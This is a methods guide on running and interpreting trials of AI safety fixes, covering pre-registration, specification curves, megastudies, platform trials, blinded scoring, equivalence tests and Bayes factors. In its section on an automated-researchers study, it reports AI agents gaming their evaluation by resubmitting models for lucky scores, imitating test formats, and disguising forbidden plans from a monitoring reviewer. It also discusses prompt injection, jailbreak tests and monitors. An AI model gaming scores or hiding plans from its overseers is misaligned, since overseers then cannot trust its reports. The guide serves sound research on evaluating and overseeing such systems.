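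The new label for the format experiment also matters, because readers should trust a registered confirmation more than an exploratory result. The project page for *Safety Under Scaffolding* still shows 62,808 answers and a reliability of 0.00. Anyone who cites a study like this should give the version date, and its author should list the changed figures in each new version.

### Registering several analyses at once

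When several analyses are equally defensible, a team can register all of them, run each one and plot the results in order of size. This plot is called a *specification curve*. If nearly all the analyses lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion does not depend on the team's choice of analysis.

Gringras's main curve had 18 analyses, from three sets of tests, three sets of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18, with the odds of a safe answer between 0.51 and 0.73 times those in the control arm. He also ran a wider, exploratory set of 384 analyses, and map-reduce lowered safety in 249 of the 256 that included it.

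The multi-agent scaffold had far less consistent effects. It slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, but 74% of the analyses in the wider set showed a significant improvement. Without pre-registration, a researcher could have chosen which of these results to publish.

The analyses in a specification curve all use the same data and often the same code, so they are not independent replications. Gringras's curve, for example, did not detect the scoring program's mistake with the pronoun. A specification curve also covers only the choices the researcher varies. Gringras had listed 29 choices in advance, but even his wider set of analyses varied only nine.

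### Recording deviations

Most teams will depart from their plan somewhere. Gringras keeps a numbered log of his departures, with the registered plan beside what he did. Four of them show how differently such changes can affect a result.

| Registered plan | What Gringras did | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | Added Mistral Large 2 before he learned which scores belonged to which arm | Little cause for concern, since he reports each model separately and readers can leave it out |
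| Limit of 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 with a scaffold | Used 1,024 for both, through a configuration error | May have cut off longer answers and made the scaffolds look worse |
| A regression with a separate baseline for each question | A simpler regression that allows for repeated use of each question | Hard to judge, because he did not fit a matching version of the registered model |
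| A specification curve of about 1,000 to 2,000 analyses | 18 main analyses and 384 exploratory ones | The check on robustness is narrower than planned |

A useful entry also gives the reason for the change, whether the team had seen any results before making it, and in which direction it could shift the outcome. Where possible, the team should also report the result under the original plan. Willroth and Atherton (2024) provide a template for reporting deviations and discuss when to update a registration and when to write a new one.

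Readers should judge a deviation by its size as well as its type. *Multi-Stage Registration*, a 2025 post on research methods, gives the example of a psychologist who planned for 100 participants. Ending up with 104 is different from ending up with 140, and removing four is different from removing 40. In the developer's trial, one failed training run out of ten would need a sentence of explanation. If she replaced four runs after seeing their scores, she could no longer call the result confirmatory.

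Gringras had to make this change of label for his own experiment on the instructions that a scaffold gives a model when it reviews its answers. He registered the experiment separately and planned to use new questions, but all 600 that he used also appear in the main study, and he did not run the registered statistical tests. He therefore presents the 14,400 results as descriptive. Telling models to look aggressively for bias lowered accuracy on the bias test in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. Often they had started answering "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. The pattern is worth following up, but it is weaker evidence than the result of a registered test.

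### Objections to pre-registration

Registration need not delay a trial much, which matters because companies update and withdraw models quickly. An ordinary registration needs nobody's approval, and a team that has properly designed a trial already knows most of what goes into it. Lack of time is a reasonable objection to registered reports, which need a journal's approval before the work begins. The team can also register what it will do if a model is withdrawn halfway through, such as analysing only the questions answered in every arm. Vaccaro recommends keeping complete records of prompts and answers, so that others can at least check the scoring after the model is withdrawn.

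Some economists who experiment with language models doubt that pre-registration achieves much when anyone can repeat an experiment in seconds for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easier to try many versions of an experiment and report only one. Published code lets others repeat the version the researcher kept, but it doesn't reveal the ones she abandoned. The economists' argument is weaker still for trials of training methods, because few outsiders can afford to repeat dozens of training runs.

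Researchers also need freedom to explore, because many discoveries about models come from following up something odd. Vaccaro says they may explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory. While investigating a registered result, Gringras noticed an effect of answer format that he had not predicted. He then settled the design of a new experiment before collecting its data. Registration still has a drawback, since a team may have to report an analysis that it later considers inferior. It makes sense to register the final comparison, on which other people will base decisions, but not every early attempt at a new intervention.

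The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher can run the whole trial in secret, keep the version that worked and then register it as a plan. Vaccaro's template asks for the pilot history and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. She concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about both, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if the researcher must also publish the raw answers.

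Secret pilots are less useful if the trial relies on material that doesn't exist when the team registers. After registration, someone outside the team could write the test questions, and a public random draw could supply the training seeds. The team could still have practised on similar questions, but it could not have chosen its design by checking results on the actual ones.

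## Running many interventions under one protocol

Pre-registration holds one team to its own plan, but a trial of a dozen interventions usually involves several teams, most of which want a particular intervention to win. The organisers should divide the work so that people who favour one intervention can't influence the result, or at least can't do so without leaving evidence.

### The roles and the order of work

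Suppose the chatbot developer and several other companies agree to test twelve fixes for sycophancy. The table shows one way to divide the work. The custodian builds none of the fixes, and holds the hidden test and the key that links code names to arms.

| Step | Who does it | What the separation prevents | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for interventions | Organiser, who publishes the budget, data rules and target models | Rules that suit one entrant | Only one kind of method can meet the rules |
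| Selection | Panel with no entries of its own | A favourite facing only weak rivals | Well-known methods are missing without a stated reason |
| Implementation | One team for all the fixes, with each developer checking their own | Extra tuning for a favourite | Logs show more attempts for one fix, or a rebuilt method misses its published result |
| Freezing | Custodian, who records a digital fingerprint of the code and trained models | Changes after the scores arrive | The fingerprint no longer matches |
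| Scoring | Separate team that sees only code names | Lenient grading of a favourite | Scorers can guess which arm an answer came from |
| Release | Organiser, who publishes every arm on one date | Losing entries disappearing | The report has fewer arms than the registration |

A call for interventions yields only those that people choose to submit. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* recommends starting the search with popular interventions and those with strong evidence. A sycophancy trial should therefore include fine-tuning on synthetic data even if its inventors don't submit it.

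The panel also has to deal with near-duplicates. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a trial of text messages encouraging pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccination. The organisers invited about 100 behavioural scientists and received more than 30 designs. They merged similar ideas, checked that the pharmacy chain could carry them out, and chose nine designs, partly by expected impact. These nine produced 22 messages. Duckworth and Milkman also allow for a final choice by lottery, which is harder to rig.

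Before anyone has a score, entrants should agree in writing not to withdraw an intervention because it did badly. They may tune it until the custodian freezes it, and any change after that counts as a new entry.

Having one team build and test every intervention makes the comparison fair, but a single mistake can spoil every arm, as Duckworth and Milkman warn. The team should first rehearse the whole process with the untreated model and one intervention that has a well-established effect. If that intervention shows no effect in the rehearsal, the team should look for a fault in its own software before spending the training budget.

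### Keeping the scorers blind

To blind the scoring, the custodian gives every trained model a random code name, mixes answers from all the arms and removes any standard phrases that reveal which arm an answer came from. The scoring team, or an LLM judge, then grades the answers. The analyst writes and runs the registered analysis with the models identified only by code name, and the custodian reveals which model each name refers to only when the analysis is final.

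Blinding can fail without anyone noticing, so the team should test it. The custodian can show scorers 100 answers, half from the control arm, and ask which ones came from a treated model. Scorers who guess would get about 50 right. If they get 80 right, the intervention has left visible traces, and the team should give more weight to outcomes a program can score.

The custodian can also enter the control arm twice under different code names. If the two copies' scores differ by more than chance would explain, something other than the interventions is affecting the scores.

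### What megastudies with people have found

Behavioural scientists have the most practice at testing many interventions under one protocol. In a *megastudy*, many teams design interventions and the organisers test them all at the same time, on one population and with one outcome. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 four-week digital programmes that encouraged members of an American gym chain to exercise. Thirty scientists from 15 universities designed the programmes in small independent teams. The best programme offered small rewards for returning to the gym after a missed workout.

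The paper's list of contributions names 33 people who designed the research and four others who analysed the data. The two roles were not fully separated, because three of the six people who supervised the analysis had also helped with the design.

Two later projects used open competitions. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which tested short online activities on American adults. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on the project of the same name, which tested five ways of re-ranking or adding to the posts people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. In the table, an intervention counts as having worked if it differed significantly from the control in the intended direction.

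| Trial | Participants | Interventions | How many worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits | 61,293 | 54 | 45% during the programme, 8% afterwards |
| Flu vaccination | Nearly 700,000 | 22 | All 22 |
| Strengthening Democracy Challenge | 32,059 | 25, chosen from 252 submissions | 23, for hostility to the other party |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | 9,386 | 5 | 2, for political polarisation |

These success rates depend as much on how the trials were run as on the interventions. The flu trial had roughly 30,000 people per message, so it could detect effects far too small to show up among the 1,100 or so people in each gym programme. The rates also depend on when effects were measured, since most of the gym programmes that worked had no measurable effect once they ended. A safety trial should likewise retest its successful interventions after any later training the developer plans to do.

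Experts were poor at predicting these results. Impartial judges failed to predict which gym programmes would work best, and forecasters for the Strengthening Democracy Challenge expected far fewer successes than it had. A selection panel should therefore keep some places for interventions it doubts. But the forecasters judged only interventions that had already passed selection, so their errors don't show that panels can't recognise a hopeless idea.

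#### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

This is the closest of the four to a trial of AI safety interventions, because the teams changed how a system behaves instead of writing messages to people. The call for entries, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), offered $60,000 in prizes and put the cost of testing one algorithm at about $50,000. Expert judges assessed the entries. Three of the five algorithms in the trial came from the competition, and the research team chose the other two.

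Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Averaged over all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, equivalent to narrowing the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only three of the ten registered outcomes changed significantly, and one of them was people's reported experience on the platforms, which got slightly worse.

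The two successful algorithms each reduced polarisation by about 0.04 standard deviations. One added news from reliable sources, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. A third algorithm, which promoted constructive posts without demoting anything, had no significant effect. Stray and colleagues could not distinguish the second and third algorithms statistically, so these results do not show that demotion made the difference. Two interventions can be equally effective even when only one has a statistically significant effect. A team that wants to rank interventions therefore has to compare them directly.

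The trial's organisation also had weaknesses. Google's Jigsaw unit part-funded the two arms that the researchers chose themselves. Both arms used Jigsaw's classifiers, and one was among the two winners. The three arms from the competition started late because of technical delays, so their participants had less time under treatment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 stayed long enough to be included in the analysis. A trial on AI models has a similar problem if the team leaves out crashed training runs without saying so.

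Running such a trial is also hard. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the project's researchers, described the difficulty of constructing good outcomes, the engineering needed for the filters and the problems of coordinating several institutions.

Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, is not convinced that we learn more from one megastudy than from an equivalent set of experiments in different settings. He points out that the gym results come from members of one chain who had signed up for a programme to build better exercise habits. The same objection applies to a trial of thirty fixes on one model, unless its only purpose is to choose a fix for that model.

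### Platform trials

All the arms of a megastudy are supposed to start and finish together. Developers keep publishing new interventions, so a trial that tests a fixed list of them soon goes out of date. Medical researchers deal with this problem through *platform trials*, in which they add and drop treatments while keeping one protocol and a control arm running.

The British RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. Hospitals assigned patients at random to usual care or to one of the drugs then available in the trial, and the main outcome was death within 28 days. In June 2020 the organisers closed the hydroxychloroquine arm because the malaria drug showed no benefit. In the final analysis, 27.0% of the patients assigned to it died, compared with 25.0% under usual care. The organisers also stopped recruiting for the dexamethasone arm that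 month because it had enough patients. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%. They had also added other treatments since the start, including the arthritis drug tocilizumab.

Once doctors knew that dexamethasone worked, they made steroids part of usual care, so later drugs were tested against a control arm that was receiving better treatment. Tocilizumab lowered deaths from 35% to 31% in a sicker group of patients, most of whom were already taking a steroid. Because usual care changed during the trial, the organisers compared each drug only with patients who could have received it but were assigned to usual care over the same period. Doctors and patients knew who was receiving which drug, but this is less likely to bias a count of deaths than a judgement of whether an answer is sycophantic.

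A standing trial of AI safety interventions could work the same way. Suppose the untreated chatbot abandons 50% of its correct answers under pressure, and fix A cuts this to 30%. The developer adopts fix A, which becomes the new control. Adding fix B then cuts the rate from 30% to 24%. A's 20-point reduction and B's 6-point reduction are not comparable, because B had far fewer abandoned answers left to prevent. In medicine, it would be unethical to withhold a proven drug to keep the comparison simple, but AI researchers can keep running the untreated model as a second control for as long as they like and test every new fix both alone and on top of current practice.

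A platform trial's hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Entrants can learn something about the questions from every score the organiser returns, and a developer who enters ten versions of one fix can keep whichever scores best. The organiser can limit the number of entries per developer and introduce new questions at set intervals. Each time the questions change, every arm still in the trial, including the controls, has to be retested.

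### One protocol at several sites

Several laboratories could split the training, which would also show whether a result depends on one team's software. But small differences in settings could determine which intervention appears to work best. Such differences gave the US, UK and Singapore institutes different scores for one model on the same mathematics test.

Suppose one site tests interventions A and B, while another tests C and D with a longer answer limit that adds five points to every score. C and D gain five points that the interventions did not cause. Each site should therefore run its own control and, if it has the resources, every intervention. The analyst can then compare the arms within each site before combining the results.

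Two checks can find most of these problems before the trial begins. In the first, every site scores the same stored set of answers, so any difference in the results comes from the scoring. In the second, each site generates and scores new answers from the untreated model. If the scores differ only in the second check, the cause is probably the settings or software that produce the answers.

### The automated researchers study

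Chen and colleagues built many of these separations into software. Their AI agents invented fixes for ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault.

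Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, its data and its settings, with no results. The software froze this text and attached it to the eventual score, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. One Claude monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the description. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved.

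**Scoring.** A separate evaluator loaded each trained model and ran three to five tests. It then combined the closed fraction $c$ from each test (the share of the possible improvement achieved) as a geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This scoring rule stops an agent from neglecting a difficult test.

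The hidden test was stored in an operating-system account that the agents could not read. According to the study's main text, the agents' briefing never mentioned this test, but an appendix describes a note telling them that one existed. The agents probably knew there was a hidden test but not which test it was. The top-ranked method beat the untreated model on the hidden test for all ten faults.

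An extra experiment shows why such a test is necessary. When agents working on prompt injection received scores from only one test, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively.

**Lost capability.** The evaluator disqualified a method if the treated model did significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so Chen and colleagues calculate that a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before failing. All ten winning methods passed, although each lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can detect a collapse but can't show that a model's abilities are unchanged. A stricter rule would require evidence that the loss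 is smaller than a limit set in advance.

#### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers, all with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. A second expert reviewed each idea before the team accepted it. The table combines results reported by Chen and colleagues. Scores are the percentage of the gap closed.

| Fault | Methods tried by agents | Best agent method | Human ideas | Best human idea that kept the model's abilities |
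|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 51% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 4 | 12% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 3 | 2% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | None |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0% |

The agents outscored the humans everywhere, but the conditions favoured them. An idea that improved most of the tests but narrowly missed one scored zero, the same as an idea that did nothing. The agents saw a score for each test after every attempt, so they could work on whichever test was causing the zero. The humans could not revise their ideas, although one human proposal described its settings as starting values to tune.

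The agents also had more attempts, so their figure is the best of roughly 150, while the human figure is the best of seven at most. Working in parallel, the five agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, or about 32 hours of agent time.

Another experiment suggests that feedback explains much of the gap. The team started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The agents could abandon the human ideas, so this doesn't prove that the ideas were equally good, but there is no sign that poor starting ideas held the humans back.

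A fair trial would give both sides the same number of scored attempts, then retrain and retest the best few methods from each.

#### How much the winning scores mean

The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, so their effects were not all luck, but those models had at most about 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced ten faults together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission in the 32-billion run got 48 points and would have won without a check on refusing harmless requests, which it failed. The best submission that passed got 22.

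The exact order at the top of the rankings means less. The team audited a few methods with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing a model in open-ended conversations, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. For deception, the untreated model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method scored 2.1 and a mid-ranked one 2.5. The team audited only four methods for each of these two faults, so it can't tell whether the benefit levels off higher in the ranking. A developer choosing from the top half could reasonably prefer a simpler method or one with fewer side effects.

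Claude models invented the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and acted as both auditor and judge in Petri. If they have a common blind spot, a method could exploit it at each of these stages without any of them flagging it. Repeating the audit with another company's model as the judge would be an easy check.

This matters most for a further experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. But the agent had tried more than 50 solutions against the same kind of Petri audit used to measure those figures, so the 65% is not an independent test result.

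Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that their approach requires faults that somebody already knows how to measure. They did not check whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas than the 28 people they recruited.

#### Attempted cheating

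After each run, a Claude monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and a second one reviewed anything suspicious. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one agent called the scoring a lottery. Ten involved training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category.

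None of the 39 became a winning method, and only one reached the top three for its fault. That one was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. The true number of attempts may be higher, because the monitors could report only what they detected. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the scoring or pick out its best runs.

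Human entrants are also tempted to resubmit. An organiser can remove most of that temptation by having the custodian score each frozen model once and average the scores when a developer retrains the same method from a new seed, instead of replacing the old score.

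## Telling a true null result from an inconclusive one

In a trial of twelve fixes, several may fail to beat the control by a statistically significant amount, but this doesn't show that they are ineffective. A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the fix did nothing. In a small trial, the same data might be no more surprising if the fix worked well. Even a trial with 80% power to detect a useful effect will miss it one time in five.

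Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, cites an estimate that about half of research papers report non-significant results as if they showed no effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise a large project that repeated cancer experiments. By one of the project's criteria, the repeat of a null result was a success if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of 15 passed. A team can almost guarantee success under that rule by making the repeat very small. Pawel and colleagues instead checked whether both studies had ruled out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit, and only 4 of the 15 passed.

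### Five explanations for a non-significant result

| Explanation | How to recognise it | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is too small to matter | The interval for the difference lies inside a margin set in advance | The fix has no useful effect on this model and test |
| There is too little data | The interval includes zero and also effects large enough to matter | The fix might or might not work |
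| The intervention was not delivered | A direct check shows that the fix did not change what it acts on | The trial did not test the fix as designed |
| The test left no room for improvement | The control almost never shows the fault | The trial could detect harm but not a useful benefit |
| The test is invalid | People reject many of the labels, or correcting the scoring changes the result | The scores do not measure the fault |

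Before interpreting the interval, the team should check that the intervention was actually delivered, that there was room for improvement, and that the test was valid. Otherwise it may report a precise null result for an intervention that was never applied.

How a team checks delivery depends on the fix. It can count how often a filter blocked something, or test whether a fine-tuned model learned its training examples. To check the room for improvement, the team can compare the control's failure rate with the smallest useful reduction. If the control fails on 6% of prompts and the smallest useful reduction is 10 percentage points, even a perfect fix could lower the rate by only 6 points. To check validity, the team can keep the well-established fix from the rehearsal as an extra arm in the main trial.

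### Equivalence testing

In an ordinary significance test, the team assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, the team instead assumes that the difference is large enough to matter, and can report a true null result if the data contradict that assumption.

The team first chooses an equivalence margin, Δ, the largest difference that would still count as no difference that matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases the margin on the smallest effect worth detecting. The team then runs two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a reduction of Δ or more, and the other whether they rule out an increase of Δ or more. If the observed difference is $d$ and its standard error is $s$, the test statistics are

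$$z_1 = \frac{d + \Delta}{s} \qquad z_2 = \frac{\Delta - d}{s}$$

Both test statistics must exceed 1.645 for the result to pass at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

Suppose the control in the invented sycophancy trial gives in to users on 30% of prompts and a fine-tuned model on 29.5%, a difference of −0.5 points. The margin is 10 points, the smallest useful reduction in the earlier worked example. As in that example, each arm uses 529 prompts, and retraining with a new seed changes an arm's true rate with a standard deviation of 6 points. The table compares trials with one and five training runs per arm, given the same observed difference.

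| | One run per arm | Five runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 8.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Ordinary p-value | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 90% interval | −15.2 to 14.2 | −8.3 to 7.3 |
| Larger p-value of the two one-sided tests | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | True null |

With five runs, the trial rules out a 10-point change in either direction, but with one run, the fix might reduce sycophancy by 15 points or increase it by 14. The ordinary p-value is slightly higher in the one-run trial, so a reader who took a high p-value as evidence of no effect would trust the weaker trial more.

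These intervals treat the run-to-run variation as known. If the team estimated it from the ten models in the five-run trial and got the same figure, the interval would widen to about −9.3 to 8.3, which still passes. With one run per arm, the team could not estimate the variation from its own data and would have to use a figure from earlier experiments.

A true null result rules out effects large enough to matter, but it does not show that the effect is exactly zero. The five-run trial is compatible with an 8-point reduction, so it would be inconclusive for the chatbot developer, who considers a five-point reduction worth paying for. Because the conclusion depends on the smallest effect that matters, researchers have to record that margin before the results arrive, as Gringras did with a 2-point margin.

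A result can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If a very large trial found a 2-point reduction with a 90% interval from 1 to 3, the fix would work, but too weakly to be worth using.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{\text{probability of the data if there is no effect}}{\text{probability of the data if there is an effect}}$$

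A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of no effect means that the data are three times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. By convention, 3 is moderate evidence for no effect and 10 is strong, while a value near 1 is inconclusive. Values well below 1 favour an effect.

To calculate the bottom half of the fraction, the team has to specify how large the effect might be if there is one. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor is then

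$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}} \times \exp\left(-\frac{d^2 \tau^2}{2s^2(s^2 + \tau^2)}\right)$$

If τ is 10 points, the Bayes factor for the sycophancy trial is 1.5 with one run per arm and 2.3 with five. If τ is 20 points, the values rise to 2.5 and 4.3. The five-run trial therefore passes the usual threshold of 3 only if the team expected large effects. A result near zero is unlikely if effects are large, so it counts heavily against that expectation. A team that wanted a null result could get one by choosing an implausibly large τ after seeing the data, so τ belongs in the pre-registration.

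Fukui (2026) gives an example of a registered threshold in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents under social pressure and measured their behaviour with an index of harmful group dynamics. One registered prediction was that an extra instruction in English, telling agents to address one another by name, would not change the index in Japanese conversations. The threshold for confirming it was a Bayes factor of at least 3 for no effect. The Bayes factor was instead 3.16 in favour of an effect, so Fukui reported that the prediction had failed. If the criterion had been a non-significant result on an ordinary test, Fukui could have met it simply by running too few simulations.

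Equivalence tests and Bayes factors can disagree because an equivalence test checks whether the effect is small enough to ignore, while the usual Bayes factor checks whether it is zero. The developer needs to know whether the fix is worth deploying, so the equivalence test suits her better. The usual Bayes factor suits a researcher whose theory predicts no effect. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019) adapts Bayes factors to equivalence trials for people who want a graded measure of evidence.

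### Too little data: novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together represent the main steps in making a virus. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

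The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They describe the trial as underpowered because, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

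The result looks more conclusive in percentage points. A rough 90% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +5 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. But a 10-point rise from 6.6% would multiply the success rate by 2.5, and few biosecurity experts would call that too small to matter. When failures or successes are rare, setting the margin as a ratio is safer.

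After the main result proved uninformative, Hong and colleagues combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than a registered primary outcome. The pooled estimate also applies to single tasks rather than the whole sequence.

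An accurate summary is that the trial found no significant difference in completing the core tasks, but could not rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage. The evidence does not support the conclusion that language models do not help novices with this work. The abstract's claim that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is weaker than that conclusion, but still hard to defend because the interval for the primary outcome includes more than a doubling. Even a precise null result would apply only to models from mid-2025.

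### An intervention that may not have been delivered

Fukui's main intervention was a system prompt of about 200 tokens that told agents to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. With Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt lowered the index of harmful dynamics in English but raised it in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". A later study tested the same prompt on GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, with ten simulations in each condition.

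That study included a manipulation check, a test of whether the intervention had its intended immediate effect. A model passed if agents with the prompt used protective language at least 1.2 times as often as agents without it. Both models passed in a pilot with three simulations per condition, but both failed in the main experiment.

| Model | Protective language in Japanese, with prompt ÷ without | Protective language in English, with prompt ÷ without | Effect on the index in Japanese (95% interval) |
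|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (earlier study) | 1.63 | 2.41 | +0.77 (0.06 to 1.92) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 | −0.50 (−1.27 to 0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 1.17 | −0.14 (−1.10 to 0.68) |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more harmful dynamics. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor Qwen showed a significant change in Japanese. Fukui concludes that the backfire is specific to Llama, but the other two models may not have followed the prompt, and their intervals are wide enough to include a moderate backfire.

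The prompt did affect GPT-4o-mini. In English, it significantly lowered the index, by 1.21 standard deviations. Protective language, one of the index's three components, did not change in that condition, so the improvement must have come from the other two. Fukui acknowledges that how the prompt affected these models remains unclear.

It would be fair to report that there was no significant backfire in two other models, but that the prompt did not reliably produce the protective language it was meant to. The data do not support the claim that the backfire occurs only in Llama, or that the prompt is harmless in Japanese on other models. The pilot's three simulations were too few to establish that the prompt worked, so a team should repeat the manipulation check on the main data.

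### A test with no room for improvement

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, studied a safety harness, software that adds safety instructions to a model's prompt, marks outside documents as untrusted and blocks some risky replies. They revised its rules automatically and tested the revised version on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the harness, the model refused all 75 harmful requests from three standard benchmarks, including ones wrapped in jailbreaks, so the harness had no harmful answers to reduce. With the harness, harmful answers rose to 2.7%.

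Documents with hidden instructions left slightly more room for improvement, since Haiku followed 8% of these instructions without the harness and none with it. Across all the attacks, though, the harness fixed three failures and introduced two (p = 1.0).

The p-value of 1.0 rests on only five prompts whose outcome changed, so it is not strong evidence that the harness does nothing. The result supports saying only that Haiku already refused these requests, so the test could not show whether the harness prevents harmful answers. Claiming that the harness does not make models safer would require a test on models that fail more often.

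Khan and colleagues later ran such a test, using a revised harness on six models and 225 attacks. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 12.9% to 7.1% in MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% in Gemma 4 31B, the two models with the highest initial rates. The other four showed no significant change. This pattern is consistent with the earlier test having too little room to show an improvement. It does not prove that the harness works, because each condition was run only once and the two significant results came from 18 tests without a correction for multiple comparisons.

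A test can also be so hard that almost everyone in both arms fails it, which was part of the problem in the biology trial.

### An invalid test

The Enmo study also shows how a faulty judge can create a result. In one round, the harness appeared to reduce the share of instructions hidden in documents that GPT-5.3-Codex followed from 18% to 10%. Khan and colleagues read the supposed failures and found that most of those recorded with the harness were harmless. The model had mentioned the hidden instruction in a summary it was asked to write, and the judge had counted this as obeying the instruction. After they corrected the judge and tested new documents, the model followed no hidden instructions in any condition, so most of the apparent benefit had come from the judge.

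The same mistake could have hidden a real benefit, because false alarms in both arms shrink the measured difference between them. Checking the judge against a human-labeled sample therefore matters as much for a null result as for a success.

### A lie detector that did not generalise

The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained are a harder case, because different parts of the result have different explanations. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models to say whether they had just lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training. On new types, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned.

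The rise to 0.95 shows that the training took effect, so a failure of delivery is unlikely. The test also left room for improvement, since Gemma's scores before training ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, already scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt, which left little room for improvement, so Hopkins and colleagues rightly call their attempts with larger models inconclusive.

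The labels are the main weakness. A second model, GPT-5, reviewed the original labels with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of them, including 46% of those for one form of sycophancy. The main experiments used the revised labels, so a quarter is not their error rate. If a quarter of the revised labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75, but these detectors scored 0.95 on familiar lies.

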